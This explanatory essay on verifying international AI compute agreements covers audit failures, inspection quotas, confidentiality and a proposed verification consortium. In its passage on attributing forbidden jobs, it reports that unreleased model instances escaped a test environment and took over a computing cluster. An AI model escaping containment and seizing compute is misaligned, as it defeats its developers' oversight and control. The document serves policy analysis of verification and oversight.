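A regulator or treaty body also needs a procedure for failed checks. Suppose the audit environment reruns the 14:05 exchange and model A produces numbers that don't match the record. Four steps could take the case from that mismatch to a decision. The times below are illustrative assumptions.

| Step | What it can settle | Time for the step | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
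| Repeat the check | Whether the audit equipment was faulty | 1 day | 1 day |
| Take a wider sample | Whether an innocent fault explains the pattern | 3 days | 4 days |
| Inspect the site | Whether the machines match the declaration | 14 days | 18 days |
| Make a finding | Who was responsible and what happens next | 30 days | 48 days |

The repeat audit should use different equipment, such as processors that imitate the original chip's rounding. If the mismatch disappears, the original audit equipment was probably at fault. If it remains, the record does not match the declaration and the operator has to explain why. Since one site could easily produce a false alarm every day, the repeat audit has to be automatic and use few resources.

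The operator should explain the failure before the verifier draws more records, so that the verifier can test the explanation against them. If engineers forgot to record a software update, every later record from the affected machines should match once the audit environment uses the new version. If a chip is faulty, only the work that ran on it should fail, regardless of what customers asked. If the operator had secretly given some customers a forbidden model, the failures would appear in those customers' records, and no single correction would fix them.

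The wider sample also helps show whether the original failure was a random fault. If the verifier checks 300 more records from the same rack and 1 percent of the rack's records are bad, the verifier has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the original failure was a random fault that affects one record in a million, the chance of finding another is about 0.03 percent. Another failure would therefore nearly rule out a random fault, though an honest mistake that affects many records would remain possible. At 108 checks a day, checking the sample takes about three days.

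A dishonest operator might write a fake software update that reproduces the suspicious numbers. To prevent this, the verifier could accept only software whose hash the operator committed to before the exchange.

If no explanation holds up, inspectors would visit the site to question staff and compare serial numbers, cables and installed software with the declaration. The operator could wipe its disks while diplomats argued about the visit, so the agreement would have to let the verifier seal the suspect racks at once. A panel would then hear both sides and decide whether the cause was an error, negligence or a deliberate violation. Signs of intent would include a disabled sensor, a forged log, or a series of errors that all freed computing time for the same hidden job.

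Even proof that a forbidden job ran doesn't establish who ordered it. An employee, a customer, an intruder or an AI system could have started it. The Institute for Progress recounts that in July 2026 several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters. An agreement could avoid much of the dispute over who ordered a job by holding operators responsible for everything that runs on their chips and letting intent affect only the penalty.

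The 48 days matter because a violator can keep working during them. In the earlier example, the training run takes 100 days and other states need 30 days to stop it, so the verifier has 70 days. The four steps would leave 22 of these for finding the first bad record. With 108 perfect checks a day, the verifier could then be 95 percent confident of catching the run only if it affected at least 0.13 percent of records. With all 70 days for checking, that minimum would be a third as large.

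Pausing the suspect racks after the wider sample would recover most of the lost time, since the violator could not use them during the remaining 44 days. An honest operator would also lose those 44 days, which it might accept for a few racks if the agreement provided compensation, but probably not for a whole site.

### Three inspections or seven

States have argued before about how many suspicious events an outsider may investigate. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Analysts could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake using seismometers, so some events would require an on-site inspection. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

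Daley argues that the two numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, not seismology. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The governments disagreed on other points too, including how inspectors would work. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive checks.

To illustrate such a quota in an AI agreement, suppose 20 alarms a year remain unexplained and one of them is a real violation. If the verifier picks sites at random, three inspections have a 15 percent chance of reaching the violation and seven have a 35 percent chance. If wider sampling first rules out 15 of the false alarms, three inspections have a 60 percent chance, and seven are more than enough to check all five remaining alarms. Better remote checks could therefore narrow a dispute over the number of inspections, but the governments would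 still have to agree on what risk to accept.

### Accusations that states avoid making

A right to inspect is useless if nobody invokes it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspect site on another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, has never received such a demand. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) observes that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator. An accusation can damage relations or reveal an intelligence source, and it embarrasses the accuser if the inspectors find nothing.

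One proposal is to let certain anomalies in computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. This would help with declared sites, where sensors and sampled records can supply the trigger, but it would help less with sites that nobody monitors. The parties would also have to agree on the trigger in advance, and a violator who knew the threshold could try to stay just below it.

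In a study of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, the parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47 percent of the time, about ten times as often as bilateral ones. A deal between only the United States and China would therefore probably start with mutual inspection. If a deal had many members, a neutral secretariat would be easier to organise, and a government would find it harder to dismiss the secretariat's findings as politically motivated.

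Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new organisation modelled on the OPCW that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup. They also propose that members promise not to obstruct each other's satellites and other national means of surveillance. All ten such promises in their data come from bilateral treaties, so including one in a multilateral treaty would be new. The promise would be especially useful for detecting undeclared compute.

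Hiring inspectors may be harder than drafting the rules. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced inspectors because it limits their service to seven years. An AI inspectorate could pay more or borrow staff from national institutes, but borrowed staff might remain loyal to the government or company that expected them back.

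### When better detection reveals more secrets

Khrushchev's worry about spying also applies to AI monitoring. In War on the Rocks, Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, connections, network traffic and how busy the chips are. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites are used for national security work.

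Daley argues that better analysis makes this worse, because software that can recognise a forbidden training run in sparse data can infer other things from the same data. A long series of harmless-looking compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages might show how reliable its chips are. The other side can store the data and reanalyse it years later with better systems. If the monitored state responds by disclosing less, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the added doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

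Designers reply that an audit need not give the verifier any data to analyse. IFP describes AI inspectors that would examine sensitive files, give only the minimum answer and then have their memory wiped. Harack and colleagues also think cryptography and purpose-built hardware could verify compliance with rules on computation while protecting each side's secrets. Daley asks for a similar property, "filterability", which would let the inspected party check what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed, but he regards it as unproven against a hostile state.

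The designers have the stronger argument about a single routine audit, since one yes-or-no answer can reveal very little. They could also hide the laboratory's pattern of activity by making a fixed number of challenges every day, however busy the chips are. Their argument is weaker for chip inventories, power data and satellite images, which the verifier needs to look for undeclared compute and which do not pass through an audit environment.

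Confidentiality is weakest after an alarm, because each further step exposes more information. A verifier that wanted to see inside a particular building might provoke a false alarm by making its own cluster disagree with the others. A quota of inspections limits this abuse, so the monitored side has a legitimate reason to prefer a quota of three visits to one of seven.

### Which agreements states could verify

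Not every agreement needs such intrusive checks. In 2025, Harack and colleagues assessed five families of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For instance, they assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that the rules might have to cover secret military and intelligence work.

Researchers found that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal, because joint institutions normally show their members how they use what they receive. States could also verify agreements to share chips or knowledge of AI risks, provided the giver accepted that the recipient might misuse them. The other two kinds of agreement, on emergency preparation and regulation, were much harder to verify. Joint detection of computing emergencies could not be verified in 2025, but might be after five years of serious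 effort. The same effort would probably make rules on data-centre computation verifiable. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify even then, partly because no military wants a rival to examine its weapons' software.

The most ambitious treaty designs rely on a kind of verification that does not exist yet. MIRI's draft agreement would set up a coalition led by the United States and China, cap the size of training runs, and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. Counting chips helps enforce the cap, but it helps much less with the research ban, because a few researchers with modest computers leave little physical evidence. Enforcing the ban would depend mostly on interviews and whistleblowers, in countries where the state may control both.

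The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a less drastic agreement, a slowdown in which both sides would keep large numbers of chips in use. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work continuously. One objection to Plan A is that a small hidden share of the chips might be enough for a dangerous system. This objection also applies to MIRI's design, though its stricter and earlier cap on chips would leave fewer to hide.

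Daley's agreement to declare large runs requires less than either. It would give warning without limiting what anyone builds, so it might be easier to sign. But a country that expects a permanent advantage from being first has little reason to warn its rival. As algorithms improve, a treaty body would also need the power to lower the threshold for declaring a run, but governments might hesitate to sign an agreement whose main term could change afterwards.

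### A consortium and a test data centre

States would need equipment that both sides had seen withstand an attack, whichever bargain they prefer. IFP notes that no organisation is responsible for having verification technology ready in time, and proposes an AI Verification Consortium to do this. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead it jointly with industry. The consortium would decide what it must be able to verify and by when, fund engineering teams, and advise diplomats on what the tools could support.

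The first step would be to get hardware to researchers. One advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes tens of millions, so AI and cloud companies would lend or donate machines that researchers could tamper with and even break.

The proposal also includes a contest between teams, each with its own cluster of less than a megawatt. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips, run real AI jobs and install verification equipment. They could win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest could provide the first realistic measurements of detection rates, false alarms and investigation times, which designers now have to assume.

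The consortium would then build a pilot data centre to test whether the separate parts work together at an acceptable cost, with intelligence agencies trying to defeat them. In the test-ban era, the Pentagon's research agency ran Project Vela to improve the detection of Soviet nuclear tests, and IFP wants the agency's successor, DARPA, to do the same for AI.

The companies in the consortium would be helping to design checks on themselves, so the outside attackers would need to be free to publish their successful attacks. China would also have little reason to trust a system that American companies and intelligence agencies had built and tested. IFP recommends that the United States and China use their existing dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes work together on the technology. Letting Chinese engineers attack the same test equipment would be a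 practical first step, though each side would learn something about how the other breaks in.
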